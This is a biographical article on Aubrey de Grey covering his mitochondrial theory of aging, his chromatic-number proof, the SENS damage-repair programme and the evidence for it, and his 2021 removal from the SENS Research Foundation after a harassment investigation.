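# Aubrey de Grey: from computer science to the campaign against aging

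## From software to a theory of mitochondrial aging

Aubrey de Grey (born 1963) is an English theorist of aging who argues that medicine could learn to repair the damage that aging does to the body, and that some people alive today might never die of old age as a result. His plan, SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence), sorts this damage into seven types and proposes a repair for each. He helped start three charities to pursue such work, one of which removed him in 2021. He came to biogerontology, the study of the biology of aging, from computer science. He told Deigin in the interview *Dr. Aubrey de Grey* that most of his supporters have a background in computing, mathematics, engineering or physics.

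De Grey received a BA in computer science from Trinity Hall, Cambridge, in 1985. He then joined Sinclair Research, the British home-computer company, as an AI researcher and software engineer. In 1986 he and a colleague, Aaron Turner, founded Man-Made Minions Ltd. to build an automatic program verifier. Such a tool tries to prove mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that testers try.

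De Grey began moving into biology after he found, in the early 1990s, that hardly any biologists were working on aging and that the few who were did not, in his view, get very far. He had always assumed that aging was the world's most important problem and that biologists must be hard at work on it. He learned otherwise largely through Adelaide Carpenter, an American fruit fly geneticist whom he met in 1990 during her sabbatical at Cambridge and married in 1991. Carpenter tutored him, and he learned the rest from textbooks, journals and conferences. He changed fields gradually and told Deigin that he switched properly in about 1995, which fits the date that MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005) gives for the start of his serious reading on aging.

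By then he already worked among biologists. Carpenter's boss needed someone who understood both computers and biology to look after FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genetics. De Grey ran its software development in Cambridge's genetics department from 1992 to 2006. This was a software job, not a faculty post, though readers who saw "Cambridge" under his papers on aging could easily have thought otherwise. In 2005 MIT Technology Review described him as the computer support for a genetics research team, with a corner of its small lab for an office. He worked on aging alongside that job, as a theorist, and ran no laboratory experiments of his own.

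Press accounts have also misreported his doctorate. McCall (2006), in *Do you want to live to be 800?*, wrote that he had a PhD in computer engineering. Cambridge awarded him a PhD in biology in December 2000, and the short biography on Edge, a website for essays and talks by scientists, correctly gives its subject as the role of mitochondria in aging. He earned it by publication, so the examiners judged his 1999 book, *The Mitochondrial Free Radical Theory of Aging*, instead of a thesis written under a supervisor.

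### The theory of the 1999 book

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that produce most of its usable energy. They take electrons from the breakdown products of food and pass them along a series of proteins in their inner membrane, called the respiratory chain, until the electrons combine with oxygen to form water. This electron flow pumps protons across the membrane. As the protons return, they drive the production of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. A few electrons leave the chain early and attach directly to oxygen, turning it into superoxide, a free radical (a molecule with an unpaired electron). Superoxide and the compounds that form from it react with nearby fats, proteins and DNA.

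Mitochondrial DNA, the small set of genes inside the mitochondria, lies very close by. Thirteen of those genes code for proteins, all of them components of the machinery just described. The American chemist Denham Harman had suggested in 1972 that free radical damage to mitochondria determines the rate of aging. Later writers developed this into a theory of a vicious cycle, in which radicals cause mutations in mitochondrial DNA, the mutations produce faulty respiratory chains, and the faulty chains leak more radicals.

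De Grey thought that the cycle did not match what microscopists saw in old tissue. If each mutation led to more mutations, an old cell should contain many different ones. Affected muscle fibers instead tended to contain a single mutation, which had somehow spread from one mitochondrion and displaced nearly all the healthy DNA in the cell. Neighboring fibers were often normal.

That is odd, because one would expect a mutant that cannot respire to lose out. It makes less ATP, and a cell should clear away its broken parts first. Some biologists proposed that mutants take over because many of the mutations are deletions, and a shorter loop of DNA takes less time to copy. De Grey objected that mutations that don't change the length can take over too. Copying also occupies only a small part of the time between a mitochondrion's divisions, so copying faster gives little advantage.

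De Grey published his own answer, "A Proposed Refinement of the Mitochondrial Free Radical Theory of Aging", in *BioEssays* in 1997. According to MIT Technology Review, the idea came to him after only a few months of reading the literature, and a specialist he contacted told him it was new. He called it "survival of the slowest". Cells that no longer divide, such as muscle and brain cells, still continually destroy and replace their mitochondria. De Grey proposed that a cell selectively destroys the mitochondria whose membranes have the most free radical damage. Healthy mitochondria produce free radicals as they respire, and these damage their membranes. Mutants with a defunct respiratory chain pass few electrons and so produce few radicals, which leaves their membranes in better condition. The cell would therefore destroy healthy mitochondria sooner, and a disproportionate number of mutants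 would survive to divide when it needed replacements.

The advantage does not have to be large. As an illustration, suppose that in each round of turnover a cell destroys 10 percent of its healthy mitochondria and 5 percent of its mutants, and that the survivors divide at the same rate to replace the loss. The ratio of mutant to healthy mitochondria then grows by a factor of about 1.056 per round. If one mitochondrion in a thousand starts as a mutant, its descendants make up half of the total after about 128 rounds.

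But if mutant mitochondria produce fewer radicals, a cell full of them is not a source of radicals in the way the vicious cycle required. Such cells are also rare, perhaps one in a hundred or fewer in most old tissues, and a body could presumably do without them. De Grey needed to explain how a few cells could harm all the others, and in 1998 he proposed the "reductive hotspot" hypothesis in the *Journal of Anti-Aging Medicine*.

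A cell without working respiration can still make some ATP by breaking down sugar, but this loads electrons onto a carrier molecule, NAD+, turning it into NADH, and the cell soon runs out of NAD+ unless it can unload the electrons somewhere. Normally the respiratory chain unloads them. De Grey pointed to a second outlet, a set of enzymes in the cell's outer membrane that can pass electrons to acceptors outside the cell. Biologists had already kept cells with no mitochondrial DNA alive in culture, provided the medium contained something that helped them get rid of these electrons. In the body, he argued, a cell taken over by mutant mitochondria would push its surplus electrons out through the outer membrane, and some of them would turn oxygen at the cell surface into superoxide. (Chemists call a substance rich in spare electrons "reduced", hence the word "reductive" in the hypothesis's name.)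 The radicals would then oxidize LDL, the particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. Cells all over the body take in LDL for its cholesterol, so they would take in the damage with it.

On this theory, a small number of cells harm the rest. A treatment could therefore remove those cells, or make them respire again, for instance by placing backup copies of the 13 genes in the cell nucleus. It would not have to slow down the chemistry of every mitochondrion. In his 1999 book, de Grey allowed that preventing the harm done by damaged mitochondrial DNA might by itself extend lifespan considerably, but he thought it more likely that such damage is one significant cause of aging and not the dominant one.

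### How the theory has fared

The observation de Grey set out to explain has held up better than his explanation. Researchers have repeatedly found old muscle fibers and neurons in which mitochondrial DNA carrying one mutation, usually a deletion, has replaced most of the normal copies. In 2001 Elson and colleagues showed by simulation that chance alone, with no advantage to the mutant, could produce such takeovers within a human lifetime. Kowald and Kirkwood replied in 2013 that chance works too slowly to account for the same pattern in short-lived animals such as mice, so there is still a case for some kind of selection, though it may not be the kind de Grey proposed. In 2008 Narendra and colleagues found that a protein called Parkin gathers on mitochondria that have lost their membrane voltage and marks them for destruction, which suggests that cells single out the broken ones. This does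 not quite rule out survival of the slowest, because the experiments relied on chemicals that collapse the voltage, and a mutant mitochondrion can often keep its voltage up by running the ATP-making enzyme in reverse. But the premise that cells preferentially destroy working mitochondria now needs direct support, and I would not call it the leading view.

The case for free radicals has weakened more. In 2013, Kennedy and colleagues sequenced mitochondrial DNA from young and old human brains and found that mutations increased with age, but most were not the type that oxidation typically causes. Copying errors fit the pattern better. In 2003, Van Remmen and colleagues reported that mice with half the normal amount of the enzyme that removes superoxide inside mitochondria had more oxidative DNA damage and more cancer, but lived about as long as other mice.

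Mitochondrial mutations can do harm. In 2004 Trifunovic and colleagues bred mice whose mitochondrial DNA-copying enzyme could not correct its own mistakes, and the animals lost hair, developed curved spines and died at around a year old. A follow-up the next year found no matching rise in free radicals. In 2007 Vermulst and colleagues showed that mice with only one faulty copy of the enzyme's gene carry far more point mutations than normal old mice but do not live clearly shorter lives. This is evidence that point mutations do not limit normal lifespan, though deletions that take over whole cells still could, and those matter most to de Grey's account.

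Researchers have done much less experimental work on the reductive hotspot hypothesis than on any of this. Its separate parts are plausible, since cells do export electrons and oxidized LDL does harm arteries, but no one appears to have traced the whole chain in a living animal, from a mutant cell to damage in distant tissue. De Grey's modest estimate of how much mitochondrial damage contributes to aging has therefore held up better than the mechanism he proposed.

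### Coloring the plane

In 2018 de Grey published a result in pure mathematics, unrelated to aging, that he had worked on in his spare time. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which dates to 1950, is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color every point of an infinite flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians knew from the start that the answer was at least four, because three colors are not enough for the Moser spindle, an arrangement of seven points. They also knew it was at most seven, because one can tile the plane with hexagons in seven colors without breaking the rule. Neither bound had improved until de Grey (2018), in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5*, raised the lower one by constructing a finite set of points that needs five colors.

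The proof derives a contradiction from small hexagons, each made up of seven points: the six corners of a hexagon with sides of length one, plus its center. With four colors available, there are only four essentially different ways to color these points, and in two of them three of the points share a color. De Grey calls this a monochromatic triple. He first built a set of 121 points that contains 52 such hexagons and showed that any four-coloring of it puts a triple in at least one of them. If no hexagon had a triple, certain pairs of points four units apart would have to share a color. He took one such pair, A and B, and rotated a copy of the figure around A until the copy of B lay one unit from B. B and its copy would both have to match A, so they would match each other, which the rule forbids for points one unit apart.

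Next he found a set of 1,345 points around a single hexagon that cannot be four-colored with a triple in that hexagon. He laid a copy of this set over each of the 52 hexagons. Any four-coloring of the combined figure would need a triple in at least one hexagon, but the copies rule out a triple in all of them, so four colors are not enough. De Grey then reduced the figure from 20,425 points to 1,581 by removing points that were unnecessary for the proof.

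The second step needed a computer, so de Grey wrote a program that colors one point, fills in every neighbor that has only one color left, and backs up when it gets stuck. About 20 free choices usually determined the colors of almost all the remaining points, so the search took only a few minutes on a MacBook Air. The 1,581-point version was small enough for standard logic-solving software, which other people used to confirm the result without having to trust his code. This result is stronger evidence of what he can do outside biology than anything in his work on mitochondria, because a stranger can check it completely.

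Other mathematicians immediately began looking for smaller examples through a Polymath project, an open online collaboration. Within weeks, Heule (2018) had reached 553 points in *Computing Small Unit-Distance Graphs with Chromatic Number 5*. In *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5*, Parts (2020) gave a proof that a person can check by hand, but still rated de Grey's proof the best known. The record stood at 509 points in 2022, according to *Coloring distance graphs on the plane* (2022), and a November 2026 paper, *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph* (2026), lowers it to 449.

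De Grey's bound stood for eight years. *Euclidean Ramsey Theory for Lines and Finite Configurations* (Hoff, Hu and Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved, in a preprint dated September 23, 2026, that five colors are not enough either. The answer is now six or seven. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean is about 24,500 lines long.

The OpenAI proof uses a very different method from de Grey's. He had suggested that compact descriptions of five-color graphs might lead to one that needs six. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof instead links arbitrary colorings to measurable ones, in which each color covers a region with a well-defined area. Mathematicians have long had stronger tools for measurable colorings. Kenneth Falconer showed in 1981 that these need at least five colors, as *Measurable obstructions for unmeasurable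 colourings* (2026) recounts, more than 35 years before de Grey proved the same for all colorings. A general theorem implies that some finite set of points must need six colors, but the proof does not identify one.

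## SENS: aging as seven kinds of repairable damage

De Grey's mitochondrial theory had suggested treating the damage and leaving the chemistry alone, and SENS extends that approach to aging as a whole. He first set it out in the paper *Time to talk SENS* (2002), written with Bruce Ames, Judith Campisi and other established biologists. He then presented it to general readers in *Ending Aging* (2007), written with the science writer Michael Rae.

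### The argument for repair

The 2002 paper divides aging into three stages. Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, produces toxins as a side effect. These toxins cause damage. The body repairs most of it, but a small share cannot be repaired and builds up over the years. This buildup eventually causes the diseases and frailty of old age.

People carry some of this damage from early in life, yet most stay well until middle age. De Grey infers that the body tolerates damage up to some threshold. A treatment would therefore only have to keep damage below the level at which disease begins, not remove all of it.

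Geriatric medicine treats the diseases of old age, which the 2002 paper calls a "losing battle" because the damage behind them keeps growing. Many biogerontologists hoped instead to slow aging by altering metabolism, for instance with a low-calorie diet or a drug that mimics one. De Grey and his coauthors expected this to delay aging only modestly, because toxins are so intrinsic to metabolism that sharply reducing them would mean redesigning it. Damage repair leaves metabolism alone and periodically clears up the resulting damage.

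Some invented numbers show why the difference could be large. Suppose a person gains two units of damage a year from birth and falls ill at age 60, with 120 units. A drug that slows the gain by a quarter, started at 50, postpones the illness by a little over three years. A repair at 50 that removes half of the existing damage postpones it by 25 years, and doctors can repeat it. But the repair has to reach every important type of damage, because any type it misses keeps accumulating and causes illness by itself.

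So de Grey needed a list that was both short and complete. According to an essay on SENS in MIT Technology Review, he could get one by comparing old bodies with young ones, without first solving the biology. Anything that healthy twenty-year-olds lack cannot be necessary for healthy life, and the known differences fall into seven categories. There were nine at first, but de Grey later folded the aging of the hormone and immune systems into the others, as García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025) recount in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*. He holds that repairing the damage requires knowing what it is, but not exactly how metabolism produces it or how it leads to disease. His usual example is a vintage car, whose owner can keep it running indefinitely by fixing the rust.

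The comparison with twenty-year-olds shows that a young body can do without a given change, but an old tissue may have come to rely on it. One of the mouse experiments on senescent cells, described below, suggests that this happens.

The repairs in the table are those listed in SENS Research Foundation's *The SENS Approach*, from a charity that de Grey co-founded.

| Type of damage | What goes wrong | Proposed repair |
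|---|---|---|
| Cell loss | Cells die and the body does not replace them, as with certain neurons in Parkinson's disease | Stem cells and tissue engineering |
| Cancerous cells | Mutations let cells divide without limit | Removing the machinery that lengthens telomeres |
| Mitochondrial mutations | Cells lose the ability to respire | Making the 13 mitochondrial proteins from genes in the nucleus |
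| Death-resistant cells | Senescent cells persist and harm their neighbors | Killing them selectively |
| Stiffening of the extracellular matrix | Chemical bonds tie together the proteins between cells, for example in artery walls | Molecules that break the bonds; tissue engineering |
| Aggregates outside cells | Proteins such as amyloid clump together | Getting the immune system to clear them |
| Aggregates inside cells | Waste builds up that the cell's recycling compartments, the lysosomes, cannot digest | New enzymes for the lysosomes |

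SENS includes mutations in nuclear DNA only as a cause of cancer. *Do the Hallmarks of Aging Make SENS? (Part Two)*, an article from the same foundation, explains that nobody can repair existing mutations, and that stimulating the cell's DNA repair machinery uses energy and can itself introduce errors. De Grey therefore proposes to treat the effects of mutations by killing senescent cells, replacing dead ones and preventing cancer. He has also argued that these mutations do little harm besides cancer within a normal lifetime. He reasons that a single mutant cell can cause a fatal cancer, so DNA maintenance had to evolve to be better than any other purpose required.

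There is some good evidence for this. In 2021 Robinson and colleagues found that people who inherit a faulty DNA-copying enzyme had far more mutations than usual in their normal cells and a high risk of cancer, but did not obviously age early. But in 2022 Cagan and colleagues compared 16 mammal species and found that long-lived ones gain mutations more slowly than short-lived ones. That would be expected if mutations drive aging, though the need to avoid cancer could produce the same pattern.

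### Copying mitochondrial genes into the nucleus

Mitochondria already import well over a thousand proteins made from genes in the nucleus. If the nucleus also held backup copies of the 13 mitochondrial genes that code for proteins, a cell could keep respiring whatever happened to its mitochondrial DNA. Biologists call expressing these genes from the nucleus allotopic expression, and the idea is older than SENS.

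An engineer first has to rewrite the gene, because mitochondria use a slightly different genetic code, and then attach a short sequence that directs the finished protein to the mitochondrion. The protein must then pass through two membranes and fit into the respiratory chain or the ATP-making enzyme. These proteins normally sit inside a membrane and repel water, so when a cell makes them in its watery interior, they tend to clump together or end up in the wrong compartment. In *Gene Therapy Tools for Diseases Caused by Mutations of the Mitochondrial Genome*, Simonov and Rastorguev (2026) identify this as the main obstacle.

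*Mitochondrial diseases*, a 2025 review, lists five of the 13 genes as successfully moved: ATP6, ATP8, ND3, ND4 and ND6. Much of this work used cultured cells, but two of the genes have now worked in mice that needed them. In *Successful Exogenous Expression of ATP8, a Mitochondrial Encoded Protein, From the Nucleus* (2021), Begelman, Brand and colleagues report breeding mice with a nuclear copy of ATP8. The protein appeared in every tissue they tested and became part of the ATP-making enzyme. The project came from SENS Research Foundation's own laboratory.

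Ai, Li and colleagues reported the latest result in September 2026, in *Allotopic expression of ND6 restores vision in a mitochondrial disease model*. They used mice with an ND6 mutation that causes a form of inherited blindness, and injected a virus carrying the rewritten gene into the animals' eyes at two months old, before symptoms began. Four months later the retina's response to bright light was 75 percent of normal, against 31 percent in untreated mutants. Mice that received the gene at 12 months, when the disease was advanced, did not recover. A backup gene cannot revive cells that have already died, so SENS would also need cell replacement to treat old people.

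In people, the most advanced treatment is lenadogene nolparvovec, which supplies ND4 to patients with the same kind of blindness. Simonov and Rastorguev report that patients still had better vision in both eyes five years later, and that no other allotopic therapy has reached late-stage trials. The size of the benefit is hard to judge. In a trial that Yu-Wai-Man and colleagues reported in 2020, doctors injected the drug into one of each patient's eyes and gave the other a sham injection. After 96 weeks, patients could read about 15 more letters on a chart with the treated eye and about 13 more with the other. The drug may have spread between the eyes, but the trial had no untreated patients to compare with.

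Backup genes are also harder to use against aging than against inherited disease. A patient with a faulty ND4 gene needs one replacement, whereas the deletions that take over old cells often remove several genes at once. The most common deletion in humans also removes five of the small RNA molecules that mitochondria use to build proteins. Without these, a mitochondrion cannot make even the proteins whose genes it still has, so the cell would need to make all 13 from genes in the nucleus. Researchers have not yet shown that backup genes, in any number, extend a normal animal's life.

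### Deleting telomerase

De Grey's plan for cancer is the most drastic part of SENS. Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA that cap the ends of chromosomes. They shorten each time a cell divides, and a cell whose telomeres run out stops dividing or dies. A tumor has to escape this limit to keep growing. About 85 to 90 percent of cancers do so by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most of the rest do so by copying DNA between chromosomes.

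In 2004, de Grey and colleagues proposed deleting the genes for telomere lengthening from every cell in the body that can divide. A drug that blocks telomerase would leave the gene in place, and some cancer cells might become resistant through mutation, but a tumor could not easily recreate a missing gene. Stem cells in the blood, gut and skin also need telomerase, and without it these tissues would eventually fail. Doctors would therefore have to replace the stem cells about once a decade with new ones grown outside the body, with long telomeres but no telomerase genes. De Grey called the scheme WILT, for whole-body interdiction of lengthening of telomeres.

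No one appears to have tried the whole procedure in an animal, and partial tests have given conflicting results. Mice without telomerase stay healthy at first because laboratory mice have very long telomeres, but their descendants inherit shorter and shorter ones. In 2000 González-Suárez and colleagues found that later generations resisted chemically induced skin tumors, but in 1999 Rudolph and colleagues had reported that such mice died younger and developed more spontaneous cancers. People who inherit very short telomeres also have more cancer than normal, perhaps because their immune systems run out of cells. De Grey would answer that replacing the stem cells prevents the shortage. That is reasonable, but it makes the plan depend entirely on a replacement technology that does not exist for most of the tissues involved.

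In 2024 US regulators approved a drug that inhibits telomerase, imetelstat, for anemia in certain patients with a bone marrow cancer. In the main trial, 40 percent of patients on the drug went at least eight weeks without a blood transfusion, compared with 15 percent on placebo. Low counts of white blood cells and platelets were common side effects, and WILT would have to overcome roughly the same problems throughout the body.

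De Grey's own mouse experiments, by contrast, have added telomerase. In 2012 Bernardes de Jesus and colleagues found that telomerase gene therapy lengthened the median life of one-year-old mice by 24 percent without causing more cancer. This does not refute WILT, because a tumor has decades to develop in a human but only about two and a half years in a mouse. But the mouse results people now cite in favor of damage repair do not support WILT as part of it.

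### Removing senescent cells

Removing senescent cells has produced the best results of any SENS category so far. These cells no longer divide, and they release substances that inflame the tissue around them. In 2016 Baker and colleagues used mice with an added gene that let a drug kill cells with a common marker of senescence. Treatment from the age of one year increased median lifespan by about a quarter. In 2018 Xu and colleagues gave ordinary mice two senolytic drugs, dasatinib and quercetin, from the age of about two years. Their median remaining life rose by 36 percent, but this added only about 6 percent to their whole lifespan because they were already old.

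Other results are less promising. Fisetin, a plant compound with senolytic effects in earlier studies, did not lengthen the lives of mice in a large multi-laboratory test that Harrison and colleagues reported in 2024. In 2020, Grosse and colleagues found that some cells with the senescence marker help line blood vessels in the liver. When the researchers removed these cells from mice, the body did not replace them, and the mice developed scarring and became less healthy. Trials in people have mostly disappointed. A senolytic for knee arthritis did no better than placebo in a 2020 trial of 183 patients. In a 2024 trial of 60 older women, Farr and colleagues found that dasatinib and quercetin did not significantly reduce bone breakdown compared with no treatment.

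### The disputes of 2005 and 2006

Most of these experiments had not yet been done when Huber Warner and 27 other biogerontologists attacked SENS in the journal *EMBO Reports* in November 2005. They objected that no SENS therapy had extended the life of any organism. The aging reference site senescence.info quotes them as writing that the plan "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community".

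De Grey replied in the same issue with *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005). He accused his critics of judging an engineering project by the standards of science. He wrote that the parts of a car do not move if someone pours burning petrol on them one at a time, and that nobody held this against Henry Ford. He also said they had not read his work properly. He said, for example, that he had always addressed the side effects of deleting telomerase, and that a drug for breaking the bonds that stiffen tissue had already reached clinical trials. He added that none of the 28 had come to his recent conference, though many who declined to sign had.

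De Grey was right that repairing one kind of damage may not add much to an animal's life if other kinds can still kill it. But engineers also check that each part works before they assemble the machine, and in 2005 several SENS therapies had no working prototype. Alagebrium, the drug he mentioned, later failed to improve exercise capacity in a trial of 102 patients with heart failure.

The objection is now out of date, since clearing senescent cells does lengthen the lives of mice. In the talk *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, de Grey (2025) called it "enormously heartening" that single treatments have some effect, because this implies that fixing one kind of damage indirectly helps with others. This is more encouraging than his car analogy implied, and it suggests that the seven categories are less separate than they appear in the table.

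In July 2005, MIT Technology Review offered a $20,000 prize for a successful challenge to SENS, with half the money from the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded. Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* reproduces the announcement, which said that any molecular biologist working on aging could win by convincing independent referees that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The judges were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the genome scientist Craig Venter, the former Microsoft technology chief Nathan Myhrvold, and two founders of technology companies, Anita Goel and Vikram Kumar. Three of the five entries met the terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, and the entrants replied.

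Nobody won the prize. The judges found that no entry had disproved SENS, but also that de Grey had not defended it convincingly. The magazine published their verdict in July 2006 as *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*. Myhrvold, who wrote for the judges, placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas" and added that he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims proved correct. The judges considered the entry by Preston Estep and colleagues the most eloquent, and the magazine awarded its $10,000 half of the prize money to that team. David Gobel of the Methuselah Foundation objected to any payment and told Live Science that it was "a perversion of the competition".

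Estep's team rejected the verdict as well. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), they complained that none of the judges was an expert on aging and that the judges had ignored evidence of misrepresentation. Their main example was epimutations, errors in the chemical marks that control which genes are active. De Grey had cited two graphs as a sign that these errors accumulate more slowly with age. Estep replied that the graphs showed gene activity in normal mice rising at every age. That is a fair reason to check de Grey's reading, but it does not disprove it, since gene activity can keep rising at a slower rate.

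The terms of the contest greatly favored de Grey, because his opponents had to show that SENS did not deserve discussion at all, which is much harder than showing that it will probably fail. Their failure to do so was not an endorsement of SENS, but it had some value for de Grey, whom 28 specialists had just dismissed.

### Hallmarks and programs

In 2013 López-Otín and colleagues published "The Hallmarks of Aging", which became the field's standard framework. They named nine hallmarks, including senescent cells, faulty mitochondria and the loss of stem cells, and added three more in 2023. The list clearly overlaps with SENS, and de Grey says the paper essentially restated what he had written a decade earlier.

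García-Barranquero and Pérez-González find real differences between SENS and the hallmarks of aging, despite their overlap. To qualify as a hallmark, a process should appear in normal aging, speed aging up when experimenters worsen it, and slow aging down when they reduce it. De Grey requires only that a kind of damage distinguish the old from the young. Proponents of the hallmarks also want to know how a treatment works, partly to anticipate side effects, while advocates of SENS mostly look at whether the damage goes down and tend to blame a lack of funding when the evidence for a therapy is thin. The experience with senescent cells favors the stricter approach. The damage did go down in the mice with scarred livers, but researchers could have predicted the harm only by knowing what the cells were doing.

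David Gems, João Pedro de Magalhães and others doubt the first premise of SENS, that damage is the main cause of aging. They think much of aging comes from genetic programs that are useful early in life and keep running afterward. These programs need not have evolved to kill. For example, after a worm finishes laying eggs, it keeps converting its own gut into yolk, and the gut wastes away. This wasting results from normal activity and doesn't need accumulated molecular damage to start it. In 2023, Lu and colleagues reported that chemical marks on DNA change with age in similar ways across 185 mammal species, often near genes that control development. Random damage alone would not be expected to produce such an orderly pattern.

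How much this weakens the case for SENS depends on what kind of harm the programs cause. If they kill cells or deposit junk, doctors can still replace the cells and remove the junk. But if the harm comes from an overactive process, there is nothing to remove, and the natural treatment is a drug that makes the process less active. Rapamycin seems to work roughly this way. In 2009 Harrison and colleagues reported that mice given it from about 20 months of age lived longer, by 14 percent in females and 9 percent in males on one measure of maximum age. Altering metabolism late in life is therefore less hopeless than the 2002 argument implied. De Grey replies that calorie restriction, which acts partly on the same pathways, works much less well in long-lived species. Two long studies in monkeys had conflicting results on whether it lengthens life, so he may be right that such treatments would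 do little for people, but there is no comparable evidence yet that repair would do more.

### His standing among researchers

De Grey said in 2025 that people in the field now regard damage repair "as gospel" and that start-up companies are working on all seven categories. The second claim is easier to accept than the first. Biologists who once avoided discussing treatments for aging now test senolytics and stem cells openly, and a paper comparing SENS with the hallmarks as two influential frameworks would have been hard to imagine in 2005. Yet *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, describes senescent cells as one of the most promising targets for longer life but notes that many people dismiss SENS as science fiction. In *Inflated expectations*, Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024) call the whole shift from basic research to anti-aging treatments premature. Researchers have accepted several of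 the repairs de Grey promoted, some of which other people had proposed before him, but most have not accepted his claim that the seven together would be enough.

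## The foundations, the 2021 removal and the mouse experiments

De Grey had no laboratory, so to test his plan he had to raise money and get other people to do the experiments. He did both mostly through charities.

### The Methuselah Foundation and its mouse prize

In 2003 de Grey and David Gobel started the Methuselah Foundation, which Edge describes as a volunteer non-profit based in Virginia. Its best-known project was the Methuselah Mouse Prize, which paid scientists for making mice live longer than any had before. A prize costs its sponsor nothing until somebody succeeds, and the competitors pay for their own attempts. By February 2007 the prize fund had reached $4.2 million.

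One award was for the longest-lived mouse and another was for treatments begun late in life. Andrzej Bartke won the first with a mouse that lacked a working receptor for growth hormone and lived 1,819 days, about a week short of five years. Stephen Spindler won the second for putting mice on a low-calorie diet when they were already old. Both researchers had altered the metabolism of their mice, an approach de Grey considered a dead end for people, but no one yet had a repair treatment that could compete.

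De Grey also became editor-in-chief of *Rejuvenation Research*, the successor to the journal in which he had published his reductive hotspot hypothesis. Cato Unbound's *Aubrey de Grey* calls it the only peer-reviewed journal focusing on intervention in aging. It gave researchers working on damage repair a place to publish when many biogerontologists wanted nothing to do with SENS. However, a paper there was weaker evidence of acceptance by the field than one in a journal de Grey did not edit.

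### The SENS Research Foundation

The Methuselah Foundation also paid for SENS research until March 2009, when de Grey and four others started a separate Californian charity, the SENS Foundation, for that research. It became the SENS Research Foundation in 2013. De Grey was its chief science officer. The foundation did the work on backup mitochondrial genes at its laboratory in Mountain View. It also paid for projects at universities and trained students.

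De Grey was one of the foundation's largest donors. He inherited about $16.5 million from his mother and gave roughly $13 million of it to the foundation. By 2013, the foundation's yearly budget had about doubled, to $4 million. Accounts differ on whether he inherited the money in 2011 or 2012, but he said 2012 in a 2018 interview.

Cryptocurrency later brought in larger sums. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave $2.4 million in 2018. In the summer of 2021 the entrepreneur Richard Heart organized a fundraiser linked to PulseChain, a cryptocurrency network he was launching. It raised more than $28 million, according to *Aubrey de Grey Did Not Receive Fair Treatment in the Investigation* (Stolyarov, 2021). That was enough to fund the foundation for more than six years at its 2019 spending of about $4.4 million a year. Within weeks the foundation removed de Grey, whose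 ideas had attracted the money.

### The 2021 investigation

On the night of August 10, 2021, two women who ran companies in the field publicly accused de Grey of sexual harassment, according to Akst's *Aubrey de Grey on Leave After Sexual Harassment Allegations*. Laura Deming, founder of the investment firm Longevity Fund, said he had harassed her when she was 17. Celine Halioua, head of Loyal, a company developing drugs to lengthen dogs' lives, accused him over his behavior toward her in 2016, when she was an intern at the foundation. She said he had told her that she had a "responsibility to have sex" with donors, according to BioSpace's *Inappropriate Sexual Behavior Allegations Confirmed Against Aubrey de Grey*. De Grey denied behaving as a predator. The foundation put him on leave while the law firm Van Dermyden Makus investigated.

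The board dismissed him on August 21, before the firm had finished its investigation. The board said he had indirectly pressured a participant in the investigation, Fierce Biotech reported. De Grey acknowledged contacting Halioua through a mutual friend. He said he wanted to encourage her to identify "the true guilty party/parties", so that she would not seem to be protecting someone, according to Endpoints News' *Anti-aging research foundation sacks CSO Aubrey de Grey*. He also said he had believed this phase of the investigation was over.

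The foundation released the firm's findings on September 10. The investigators had held 37 interviews with 25 witnesses and reviewed thousands of de Grey's emails, according to Fierce Biotech's *Independent report confirms sexual harassment claims against anti-aging researcher de Grey*. They substantiated these allegations:

- In 2012 he sent one of the women two emails of a sexual nature, when she was 17 and 18, with the aim of starting a romantic or sexual relationship.
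- At a dinner at the University of Oxford he pressed the other woman to use her sexuality to win over donors.
- He interfered with the investigation by approaching a witness through a third party and by repeatedly posting about the case. BioSpace adds that he knowingly ignored several instructions to keep it confidential.

Contrary to one allegation, the investigators found that he had no part in cutting off the second woman's doctoral funding. In its account of the interference, BioSpace wrote that he tried to contact both women, but the passage it quotes from the findings refers to a single witness.

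The same firm then investigated reports about his behavior toward other people. In October it concluded that there may have been some further boundary-crossing and unprofessional conduct, limited in extent, over 12 years, according to *Investigation of Dr. Aubrey de Grey Concludes*, an article on the news site Lifespan.io. The site disclosed that de Grey was an adviser to the charity behind it. The article adds that the foundation had said several times that it dismissed him for contacting a witness, not because of the harassment allegations.

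De Grey said he regretted the 2012 emails but denied any "improper intent", which contradicts the investigators' finding about the emails' purpose. He rejected Halioua's account and argued that someone had solicited the complaints because of a dispute over personnel changes at the foundation.

His supporters attacked the investigation. Stolyarov objected that the board had paid for it and dismissed de Grey before knowing the result, and that the investigators needed only to think an event more likely than not. He also suspected that some directors wanted control of the PulseChain money, but offered no direct evidence of their motives. The standard of proof matters much more for the dinner remark, which de Grey disputes, than for the contact with Halioua, which he admitted and which was the stated ground for dismissal. The firm also cleared him over the doctoral funding, which it would have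 had little reason to do if it were set on giving the board the answer it wanted.

### Attempts at reconciliation, and the lawsuits

The board kept some ties with de Grey after dismissing him. In November 2021 one director, Kevin Perrott, wrote on Facebook that his goal was for de Grey to return. In March 2022 the foundation stated that the investigation had substantiated "instances of poor judgment and boundary-crossing behaviors" but that "Dr. de Grey is not a sexual predator". The foundation was rejecting the label Halioua had used in the title of her blog post, but it did not withdraw any of the findings. Four directors stepped down in the same week, and SENS Research Foundation's *Announcement from the SRF Board of Directors* (2022) gave their professional and personal lives as the reason.

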